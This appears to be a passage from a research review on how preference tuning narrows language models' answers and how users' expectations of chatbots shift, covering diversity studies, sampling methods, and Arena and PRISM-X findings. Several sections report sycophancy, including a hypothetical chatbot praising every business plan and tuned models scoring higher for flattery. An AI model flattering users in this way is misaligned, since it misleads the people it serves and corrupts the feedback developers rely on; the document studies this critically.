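Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, goes further, claiming that training on human feedback doesn't worsen the style people associate with AI. Mahapatra counted 24 features of style, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each model, then divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in human writing and averaged the results. An average of 10 means a model uses these features ten times as often as people do.

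Mahapatra compared four base models with their tuned versions. The average rose from 8.1 to 104.6 for OLMo-1B, from 4.0 to 10.9 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.9 to 7.0 for Mistral-7B. It fell from 12.4 to 10.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. None of the changes was statistically significant (p-values between 0.26 and 0.89), and Mahapatra concludes that the distinctive style doesn't come from alignment training.

The results are too uncertain to support that conclusion. A nonsignificant result means the test couldn't rule out chance, and with so few pairs and such uneven features, it could easily have missed a real effect. Three of the four averages more than doubled. The averages are also unstable. The tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human texts, which alone contributes about 87 to its average of 104.6. Only the two Llama models had been through RLHF, and their averages moved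 in opposite directions.

The study also measured something different from what Karouzos and colleagues did. It compared models' style with human writing, which bears on how conventional their answers are, but it didn't test whether a model's answers resemble one another. A model might use headings at the same rate before and after tuning but draw on far fewer topics and arguments afterward.

In Mahapatra's study, the model that used "delve into" most was Llama-3.1-8B, at about 178 times the rate in the human texts. This was a base model, which had not been trained on people's ratings. Mahapatra suggests that requests for explanations lead models into a formal style in which such phrases are common. The model may instead have learned the phrase from chatbots, if its training data included web text from after ChatGPT's release. In either case, a model can have a habit before its developer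 collects any ratings for it.

### The causal claim that survives

There is evidence that preference tuning can narrow a model's answers, by an amount that depends on the task, the data and how much variety earlier stages left. Kirk and colleagues found a loss of variety in summaries, and Karouzos and colleagues found one in the Instruct line. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that approval training is the main cause of narrowing. In the Olmo 3 study, the largest average loss came when a model was trained to imitate two others.

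Human approval may still have contributed to that loss through the teacher models. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with preference-based rewards, and OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human ratings. A student model that copies their answers could pick up habits that raters rewarded, even if nobody rates the student. None of these studies measured how much narrowing passes from teacher to student this way.

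A more direct experiment would give copies of one fine-tuned model the same preference training, changing only the ratings. One copy could learn from people's real choices, and another from those choices adjusted to remove any preference for typical text. If the first became much narrower than the second, raters' preference for typical text would be a cause of the narrowing.

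## Whether the variety is lost or only missing from default answers

A model that tells the scarecrow joke whenever someone asks for a joke may still be able to tell hundreds of others. In that case, its default answer, the one it gives to a request without instructions about style or variety, is narrow even though its repertoire, everything it can produce with a suitable prompt, is not. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. The narrow default does little harm in that case because the user can override it.

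Whether the variety is lost or only missing from default answers determines if a developer can restore it with a better prompt or needs to train the model differently. The distinction matters less for what users expect. People who want a joke mostly just ask for one, so they never see the jokes that a better prompt would have produced. Narrow default answers could therefore shape their expectations even if the model could still produce as wide a range as the base model.

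Raising the temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, but it recovers little hidden variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They ranked a model's candidates for the next token, had the model finish its answer from each one, and used another model to judge whether the result made sense. A few sensible tokens took most of the probability. Other sensible tokens ranked much lower, mixed with ones that led to nonsense, so a higher temperature makes the model pick both kinds more often.

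Filtering out unlikely tokens doesn't solve this, because the losses compound. If a filter strict enough to exclude nonsense also discards a tenth of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, the model can still produce only about 12% of them. The researchers found these problems across 14 models, and larger models ranked sensible tokens only slightly better.

### Asking for five answers instead of one

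Zhang and colleagues, who estimated raters' preference for typical text, change the request instead. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, gives the model a standing instruction to answer each request with five possible responses, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. The user then makes a request, such as for a short story about a bear.

Suppose the model returns five stories with probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. A program can pick one at random using those probabilities, so the most likely story comes up 35% of the time. A user can also ask only for responses with probabilities below 0.10, which pushes the model towards rarer stories. The model writes these probabilities itself, and they may not match how often it would give each answer.

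The method relies on the idea that a narrow model gives the most typical answer to any request. If someone asks for a coffee joke, the most typical answer is a single joke, but if they ask for five jokes with probabilities, it is a spread of jokes, which may resemble the spread in the text the base model learned from. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the states, its answer was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

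For poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. Scores in a human evaluation rose by 25.7%, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. More capable models gained more. The method recovered about two-thirds of a base model's diversity, so the models could still produce much of the variety missing from their default answers.

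These comparisons pool all the answers from each list. A model that writes five stories together can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do across separate conversations. If different users' lists resemble each other, two users who each take one story from their own list will get less variety than the pooled figures suggest.

A plain list may work as well as one with probabilities, though Zhang and colleagues credit the probabilities for the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the two on simple questions with many answers. Allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked to list them all, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3% with the same two prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that their method did better than plain lists on creative writing, so the probabilities may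 help more when nobody can list the good answers in advance.

### Describing a mix without producing it

A list helps only if the answers come in the same response. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o in 200 separate calls to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it settled on B. When they asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1.

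The researchers measured these failures by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.30 for a model that always answers A in the 70 to 30 case. Across eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, including one that named the model's bias and one that walked it through a sampling procedure, the average distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When the researchers asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, the average fell to 0.03.

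That contrast is limited evidence, because the prompt had already stated the target distribution and the model only had to repeat it. A test on 100 opinion questions from American surveys is more informative, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. The researchers first had GPT-4o play 100 people of different ages, incomes, parties and so on, with one call for each. The distance from the real survey results was 0.46. A single call that asked how the population would answer reduced the distance to 0.22. The model could therefore describe a range of opinion that its separate answers did not show, although it still assigned more than a fifth of the described answers to the wrong options.

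Tuning made the sampling failure worse. Across five targets, the base versions of three small models had average distances from the target of about 0.2, while the tuned versions ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checked rewards. One of the three small models, Mistral 7B, had no RLHF stage, so approval ratings aren't necessary for the effect.

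Raising the temperature couldn't fix this either. For some targets, GPT-4o favoured one answer so heavily that restoring a 70 to 30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows no more than 2. Forbidding the favourite answer only produced a new favourite. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its answers, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Shuffling the answer options and varying the phrasing from call to call helped somewhat, reducing the distance on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Jang and colleagues expect that a lasting fix will have to come from the training objective, but they didn't train a model to test this.

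### When a model stops following the other view

A user may want one particular uncommon answer instead of a varied set. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can stop a model from giving such an answer even when the user asks for it. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

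The questions cover six value scales, such as individualism against collectivism. For each scale, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 copies per model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on examples, and also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF. They held back about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

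Early in the first pass through the training questions, the fine-tuned models already chose the trained side by default on nearly all the test questions, but they could still take the other side on request. With more training they lost that ability, and they lost it faster when the KL penalty was weaker, under both DPO and RLHF. By the end, telling the fine-tuned Llama model to value flexibility would rarely have changed its advice about the trip.

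Dierking and colleagues then found that the models mostly failed to identify which answer fitted the instruction, rather than refusing to follow it. A little further training on matching answers to values raised the Llama model's success at both matching and following instructions from near zero to over 90%, while its new default largely remained. This fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other view hard to reach but hadn't erased it. However, the matching questions closely resembled the steering instructions, so the model may partly have relearned how to handle that kind of prompt.

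The models could take the other side for longer when they answered in their own words. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it. The training was also deliberately extreme, with every example favouring the same side in most runs, and the researchers say it isn't meant to represent deployed models. The results show that enough one-sided training can narrow the range of answers a user can get by asking, but not that this has happened to commercial chatbots.

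### How far prompting goes

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo 3 models that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. But they tested this by switching off the models' reasoning, not by asking for varied answers, so their result doesn't count against Verbalized Sampling.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tests this question more directly. It compares base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each tuned model wrote stories in response to a plain request, after brainstorming ideas, and as one of several stories in a conversation that asked for variety. Another model labelled eight features of each story, including genre, location and the main character's name, and the researchers measured how widely the labels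 varied.

Asking for several stories together made the tuned models' stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models'. Variety increased with size among base models and usually decreased with size among tuned models. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that more capable models gain more from their method, because a model whose default answers are less varied has more to gain.

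*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored the original pretrained weights in some layers of tuned models. With the same Verbalized Sampling prompt, the restored models gave a wider range of answers to open-ended questions than ordinary tuned models did, and precision stayed high. Evidently, the prompt alone had not brought out all the variety that remained in the tuned models.

Prompting can therefore make a model's answers much more varied without restoring all of the base model's variety. Full recovery may not be the right goal, because some of that variety comes from stories that stray from the request or become incoherent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead compares models' variety with that of people's own answers. None of the three prompting studies makes this comparison for stories, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining gap matters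 to a reader.

### Choosing rare answers as winners

Prompts change the answers only for people who use them. To change the default, a developer has to change the product or the training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO training formula but changes how the pairs of answers it trains on are chosen. Usually, the highest-scoring answer in a batch is the winner and the lowest-scoring one is the loser. The paper's method, DivPO, uses the rarest of the good answers as the winner and the most common of the poor ones as the loser.

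A setting called ρ (rho) determines which answers count as good or poor. If the rewards in a batch run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, answers scoring at least 7 are good and those scoring at most 3 are poor. A higher ρ includes more answers, which increases variety but usually lowers quality. The developer can measure an answer's rarity by the probability the model gives it, by how often its words appear in the other answers, or by asking another model.

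The researchers first asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The model named more than one in ten of them Astrid. The reward checked only whether the output had the right format, so all valid answers scored the same and the choice between them depended only on rarity. Averaged across names, places and jobs, the share of distinct entries among valid answers was 24% before training, 8.5% after the online version of DPO, which generates new answers as it trains, and 54% after online DivPO.

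Part of DPO's apparent loss comes from how these percentages are calculated. The original model got the format right less than half the time, and a smaller set of valid answers contains fewer repeats. In 10,000 attempts, the original model produced about 1,390 different first names, compared with 1,160 for DPO and 5,190 for DivPO, so DivPO's advantage over DPO is still large.

In a second task, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO with ρ at 30% produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, but its reward model score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. The DivPO model used 58 different words and received the same average score.

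DivPO's advantage shrank when the original Llama model turned the lists into full stories. Stories based on DivPO's lists contained about 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. No people judged the stories, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the difference.

DivPO can also only promote answers the model still gives. An answer that appears once in 25,000 tries, like the minority policy in Slocum and colleagues' example, would turn up in about one in 250 batches of 100. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, avoid this limit by adding answers from the base model. They have the tuned model rewrite those answers, filter out unsafe or unhelpful ones, and build preference pairs that favour answers unlike the rest.

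### Leaving the choice of subject to the base model

Springer and colleagues propose a larger change that begins in pretraining, before a model becomes an assistant. They put short tags in front of each passage to describe its content. The tags for a passage about a family preparing for someone to leave might include the topic "family relationships", the action "departure" and the names of the people. The model learns to write both the tags and the text.

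The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning carry tags too, but the researchers exclude nearly all of these from the training signal. The model learns how to write a good answer for given tags without learning to prefer the tags that happen to be common in the examples. In use, it first writes some tags, then an answer to match, and the user sees only the answer. If z stands for the tags, the intended probability of answer y to prompt x is

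P(y|x) = Σ_z R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z)

The method is designed to keep R, the probability of the tags, as it was after pretraining, while fine-tuning changes Q, the probability of the answer given the tags. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, so a model trained on narrow examples gets better at answering but also produces a narrower range of subjects.

On stories, a base model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56 for variety. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88, while the model with tags scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the lost variety. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. When the model with tags skipped the tags and answered directly, its variety fell to 7.01. Adding tags only during fine-tuning didn't help much either, so a developer would have to repeat an existing chatbot's pretraining to apply the full method.

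The experiments stopped at supervised fine-tuning. If the developer then trained the model on people's ratings of whole answers, and raters preferred certain subjects, that training could narrow the choice of tags again unless it also left the tags out.

### Stories that differ everywhere except in their shape

Lanchantin and colleagues counted words, and Springer and colleagues mostly counted features such as names and locations. Stories can differ in all of these and still follow the same plot. One might be about a fisherman in Lagos and another about a nurse in Oslo, yet both might open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticises the usual measures because they count repeated words or compare embeddings without specifying which properties of a story are worth keeping.

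*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines two such properties: a story's emotional arc and the type of opening it uses. Both became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Measures based on words or embeddings can miss this, so a method may appear to have solved the problem when it has only moved the repetition to a level nobody was measuring.

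The paper's preliminary explanation is that the training ratings contain unstated preferences for certain arcs and openings, which training amplifies. This would fit the effect of a small β, which could turn a slight preference for hopeful endings into a strong one while names and settings stayed varied. A developer could test this by balancing the winning and losing stories for arc and opening before training, then checking whether the variety returns.

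## What users expect, and whether their standards move

Someone who has read many chatbot stories may come to expect a hopeful ending. The reader may predict that the next story will end hopefully, believe that it should, or see a sad ending as bad writing. Any of these would fit the third premise, that people form expectations around a model's answers, but they could affect later ratings differently.

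Users have predictive expectations about what a model will do and normative expectations about what it ought to do. A user's reference standard is the level of quality, formed by experience, that they judge answers against. A norm is a normative expectation that a group shares, and people who see someone or something break it complain or penalize the breach in some other way.

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her business plans every week, and it always calls them brilliant. She comes to predict flattery, but she thinks it is wrong because an assistant ought to tell her what might fail. Still, after months of warm replies, she judges every answer against that level of warmth. When an update makes the chatbot blunt, its answer seems cold and she presses thumbs down, even though it did what she thinks an assistant should do. If many users felt they were owed warmth and protested when it disappeared,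 as some did after OpenAI released GPT-5, they would be enforcing a norm.

A developer who surveyed this woman about her wishes would learn that she wants a more honest chatbot, but training on her ratings would make the chatbot flatter her. Researchers therefore can't infer one kind of expectation from another.

Predictive expectations are the simplest to record. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) asked 450 people, before a chat with ChatGPT, how fully they expected it to manage each of 18 tasks, such as checking a fact or summarising information from the web. Several of these expectations were associated with how often people had used ChatGPT, search engines and voice assistants. People may carry predictions over from one tool to another, or those who expected more of these tools may have used them more.

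During the chat, participants marked whether each answer exceeded, met or missed their expectations. When an answer fell short, they tended to write more detailed prompts afterward. An unmet expectation can therefore affect what users ask for next as well as their rating of the answer.

### Why the same answer can start to disappoint

Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it got worse. Sometimes they are right, because a company can change a model without changing its name. But users can also find the same answer disappointing because their standards have risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses two psychological theories to explain how this can happen.

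According to expectation-confirmation theory, which grew out of consumer research published in 1980, satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what the buyer expected. An answer worth six out of ten disappoints a user who expected a seven but pleases one who expected a five. Falling short of expectations affects satisfaction more than exceeding them does. Researchers who apply the theory to software usually measure people's expectations of one product and track how these change with use.

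According to adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, people judge each thing against a standard formed from all the similar things they have encountered. A two-kilogram bag feels heavy to someone who has been sorting letters but light to someone who has been carrying bricks. Similarly, a person who tries a better chatbot from another company may start to find the old one poor, even if they never expected it to improve.

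The theories lead to different predictions about a model that never changes. If users compare it only with what they expect of that model, their expectations should come to match its real quality as they use it, and their satisfaction should settle. If they compare it with all the chatbots they have used, they should judge it more harshly as the others improve.

### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

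Votes on Chatbot Arena, the comparison site now called Arena, provide a way to test this. A visitor compares answers from two models and can pick one, declare a tie or vote that "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues kept only votes on models with fixed versions, which were either open-weight models or dated releases that companies publish as unchanging, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314. They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

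They describe a vote with a simple threshold model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold r. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise prefers the better answer. If the qualities are 5 and 6, a voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second answer, and one with a threshold of 7 rejects both. The two voters would still agree about which answer is better. Rising thresholds should therefore produce more rejections without making people change their minds about which model is stronger.

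The researchers compared each pair of models only with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Across the whole period, voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time. A simpler comparison also showed a rise. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose for every one of these pairs, and their overall rate went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

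Over the roughly seven months of 2024 that the data cover, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner. That share showed no trend, and the 95% interval for its total change over the same months runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points.

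The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, then settled four to six points below where it started. Few people were voting then, and they were voting on a small set of early models, so the fall may not mean much. But the finding that standards rose while the ranking held is based on data from late 2023 and 2024.

### Other reasons for the extra rejections

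Rejections could have risen even if voters hadn't changed. People may have started to ask harder questions, the companies running the models may have changed their settings, or the website's layout may have affected the votes. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility, and the rise remained in every test.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
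| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Votes from 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Pairs of models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
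| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Prompts are the hardest of these to rule out. The voting records have labels for features such as language, code, maths and difficulty, but contain no text. Controlling for these labels, prompt length and whether the conversation continued reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points. But these features explain just 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so a lot about the prompts remains unmeasured. The researchers calculated that prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation to remove the trend, assuming the unmeasured features mattered as much as the measured ones.

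Voters' questions can also become harder for a fixed model as time passes. A model that learned from text up to 2022 can't answer a question about the news of 2024 unless someone supplies the facts, and its opponent may be equally out of date. The difficulty labels don't show whether a question is about recent events. Outdated knowledge could account for some of the extra rejections, but it would have to affect about one vote in seven to explain the whole rise in 2024.

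A fixed version of a model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Only eight of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed their test for stable answer length. The trend was smaller for pairs of these eight models than for the full set, but still clearly above zero. It may be smaller because of the particular models and months covered, so the difference doesn't show how much changed settings contributed to the rise.

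Changes to the website seem unlikely to explain it. The researchers found 56 changes to the voting page's code, 11 of them major. The share of rejections jumped no more around the major changes than around comparison dates.

### Returning voters and newcomers

When Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, the same voters rejected both answers more often as time went on, by 1.90 points a month. This suggests that the rise doesn't come only from a change in who was voting, such as sceptics replacing early enthusiasts. The rise was 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, though this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes and is less precise.

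Newcomers also became harder to please. By August 2024, first-time voters were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than first-time voters judging the same pair in May 2023. They hadn't voted on Arena before, so their higher standards probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from using other chatbots.

A "voter" here is a network address, not a person. Everyone in an office may appear as one voter, and a regular visitor with a new internet connection may appear as a newcomer. So some apparent newcomers could have picked up their standards on the site.

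If standards rise with experience, they seem to do so slowly. The site assigns the models each visitor sees, so the researchers could test whether seeing a strong pair made someone harsher in the next vote, and it did not. In one version of the test, voters were slightly more lenient afterwards. This fits the idea that people's standards combine many past experiences, because a single comparison should then hardly change them.

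A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across the whole site, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6% of the time) as at the start (19.4%). Better models had replaced weaker ones, but voters also judged any given pair more harshly.

### A higher bar or a closer look

Chen and colleagues call voters pickier whether they raised their thresholds or examined the answers more closely, and can't tell which happened. Closer scrutiny would mean that people had become better at spotting faults, not that they had come to demand more. Suppose a voter accepts any answer they rate 5 or higher, and at first rates an answer 6. After learning that chatbots invent references, the voter checks the references, finds a false one and lowers the rating to 4. The voter now rejects an answer that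 once passed, even though the threshold is still 5.

The researchers also didn't measure which other AI systems each voter had used. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over these months, so anything else that grew steadily, perhaps public suspicion of AI, would fit the votes equally well. Adaptation-level theory explains why newcomers and regular voters would both become harsher, but the data don't show that better models caused this change.

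Arena's visitors are also people who choose to compare chatbots. Someone who uses one assistant to write emails may notice progress in other assistants much later, or never. The votes end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since.

A rise in "both are bad" votes could reflect voters wanting more accuracy, growing tired of a style that most chatbots share, or both. If both answers opened with praise and ended with a neat summary, someone sick of that style might reject both without changing their mind about which model was stronger. Telling these explanations apart would require the text of the answers as well as the records.

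Whether rising standards affect training depends on the kind of rating. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. If voters demand more of both answers but still prefer the same one, a reward model trained on their choices learns the same thing as before. A thumbs up or down does depend on the user's standards, because the user judges a single answer. Chen and colleagues warn that developers who combine these ratings from different years are mixing different standards.

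Of 18 models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections in their own pairs. The average rise was 1.40 points a month, but it fell to 0.19 when the researchers corrected it by subtracting the monthly changes they had measured on other models' pairs. A company could make a similar correction by continuing to collect ratings of a few old models, which would help it tell whether its product had become worse or its users had become harder to please.

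### What people say they want after two years

The threshold model describes how good an answer must be, but people could demand much better answers while still wanting the same kind of assistant. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people directly what kind of assistant they wanted. The lead author is Hannah Rose Kirk, not Robert Kirk, who studied the variety of summaries.

In 2023, the PRISM study asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to describe in two to five sentences how they wanted AI to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them took part again. The share of this group who used chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. About three-quarters used chatbots more often than before.

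When the researchers showed participants their old statements, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences, but 46.8% edited them when given the option. The researchers sorted the wishes in the statements into groups, and only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

The 92% figure probably understates how much people's wishes changed. People can easily endorse their own words, and they did not have to describe their wishes afresh. The edits, which Kirk and colleagues call small, changed an average of 121 characters, about a sentence, in statements only a few sentences long. The people who returned may also differ from the roughly two-thirds who did not.

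Even so, what these people said they wanted didn't change greatly over two years of rapidly growing use. There is little sign here that using chatbots taught them that an assistant should behave as chatbots do. But the statements were broad. Someone who asked for clear and honest answers in both years could still have come to think that a clear answer needs headings and bullet points.

The same participants also compared four models in conversation, without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, a copy that the researchers had tuned with DPO on the group's 2023 ratings, a version that had also learned from each person's own ratings, and one that received a description of the person in its prompt. When shown one answer from each, people chose the ordinary model 22.0% of the time, the two tuned models 28.5% and 31.8%, and the one with the description 17.7%.

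Ratings from 2023 could still improve a model for the same people in 2025, so their tastes had not changed completely. But one of the tastes that lasted was for longer answers. The tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model. Once the researchers accounted for length, the advantage of the model trained on the group's ratings shrank sharply, while the personalised model kept a significant lead.

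Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score each conversation for sycophancy, which they defined as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. The tuned models scored half a point higher than the others on a ten-point scale. Among conversations similar in length, specificity and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Participants could have given these higher ratings without noticing the sycophancy or approving of it.

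This makes the business-plan example plausible, but the study didn't measure whether people had predicted the flattery or thought it wrong. The scores also came from another AI model, which may have counted ordinary kindness as flattery.

### What people hear about a model before they use it

Many users form an impression of a model from an advert, a ranking or a colleague before they first use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether this impression lasts once people use the model. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each person first saw a page describing a model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might have read that it was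 GPT-5.

The participants then worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They rated the model before and after the tasks, and GPT-5 scored what they produced.

Before using the model, people who had read a description of a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. After the tasks, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap didn't fully close. Participants used their model for only one session, so further use might have closed the gap.

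The quality of the work depended on the model actually used. Each step up among a company's three models raised scores by 0.44 standard deviations. Describing the model one step more favorably, such as with an inflated description instead of an accurate one, was associated with a rise of only 0.14, which could easily be chance. But the published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, so a flattering description might have helped almost as much as a better model. Small effects were also hard to detect because the strongest models could never be described as better than they were, nor the weakest as worse.

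The descriptions did affect how people worked on the phrases. Those who expected a strong model sent more messages, and more of these were commands, while those who expected a weak one wrote longer messages and more often treated the task as a joint effort. People also submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording when they expected a strong model, with a similarity of 0.32 compared with 0.17. Expectations could therefore make people's work more alike even if the model stays the same, because people who trust its suggestions may copy more of them.

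Two things predicted how a person's impression of the model changed: whether it had met their expectations, and whether they had gained confidence in working with it. Performance didn't significantly predict the change. However, the comparison is biased towards finding a link with feelings rather than performance. Someone who enjoyed the session would probably say both that the model had met expectations and that it seemed intelligent. GPT-5's performance scores were also noisy, with a correlation of only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, which would make a real link with impressions harder to detect.

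Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings on sites like Arena partly measure how well a company has managed expectations. Their experiment doesn't support this for blind votes, because their participants had read a name and a description, which Arena's voters don't see before voting. A voter who recognised a model from its style could still be influenced by its reputation. The finding applies more directly to rating buttons inside a product, where the user usually knows whose model it is and may have read claims that it is the best so far.

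### Expecting less comfort from a machine

People also have expectations about machines in general. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 48 questions that sound like requests for information but are meant to get reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?" After checking that the questions were realistic, they asked one group of people what kind of support the asker mainly wanted. The group chose comfort or encouragement, rather than information, 94% of the time. Another group imagined putting the same questions to an AI system, and expected comfort or encouragement 58% of the time.

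The researchers found a smaller gap, 68% for a person and 54% for an AI system, with 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

The gap between the two groups is hard to interpret because they answered different questions. One was about what someone seeks, which is a wish, while the other was about what someone expects from an AI system, which may be only a prediction. A person with a headache might want comfort from a chatbot but doubt that it would offer any. The difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the groups nearly agreed on 48 matching questions that plainly asked for information, with 80% and 77% choosing information.

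A third comparison used more similar wording. People read 90 texts, described either as messages or as messages to an AI, and judged what each writer wanted. They thought the writers wanted more information and practical help when the texts were described as messages to an AI. This supports the idea that people want different things from a machine than from a person, though the readers were judging other people's wishes, not reporting their own.

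Cheng and colleagues suggest that models flatter users partly because they learned from conversations between people and don't adjust for what people expect from a machine. If so, a model can fail to meet its users' expectations even when it imitates human conversation well. But the participants in *PRISM-X* gave higher ratings to conversations that scored higher for flattery. People may expect facts from a machine, and even think it should stick to them, yet rate it higher when it also takes their side. Nobody has yet shown this pattern in the same people. The two studies recruited different participants and gave them different tasks.

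The evidence so far suggests that standards of quality rose, at least among Arena's voters, while the *PRISM-X* participants' stated wishes changed little. Neither result shows that training on approval taught people to expect a particular style. Chen and colleagues had no record of the answers' style, and Kirk and colleagues didn't compare people who had used differently tuned chatbots. Morabito and colleagues' experiment used descriptions of ability, and Cheng and colleagues asked about kinds of support without recording what had shaped people's answers. A direct test would give similar people models that differ only in their preference training, let them use the models long enough to form habits, and then ask what they think an answer will and should look like. Experiments that assign people to one kind of AI for several weeks come closer to this test.

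## Whether repeated use changes what people want

Voters on Arena became harder to please over fifteen months, but no one assigned them to particular chatbots, so we can't tell from their votes what raised their standards. If researchers instead randomly assign people to AIs that behave differently, and the groups end up wanting different things, the difference in the AIs' behaviour is the likely cause.

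### Three weeks with an AI that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. All the AI versions used were OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a second step removed any remaining affirming language. Two of the studies added a challenging version that looked for flaws in the user's reasoning.

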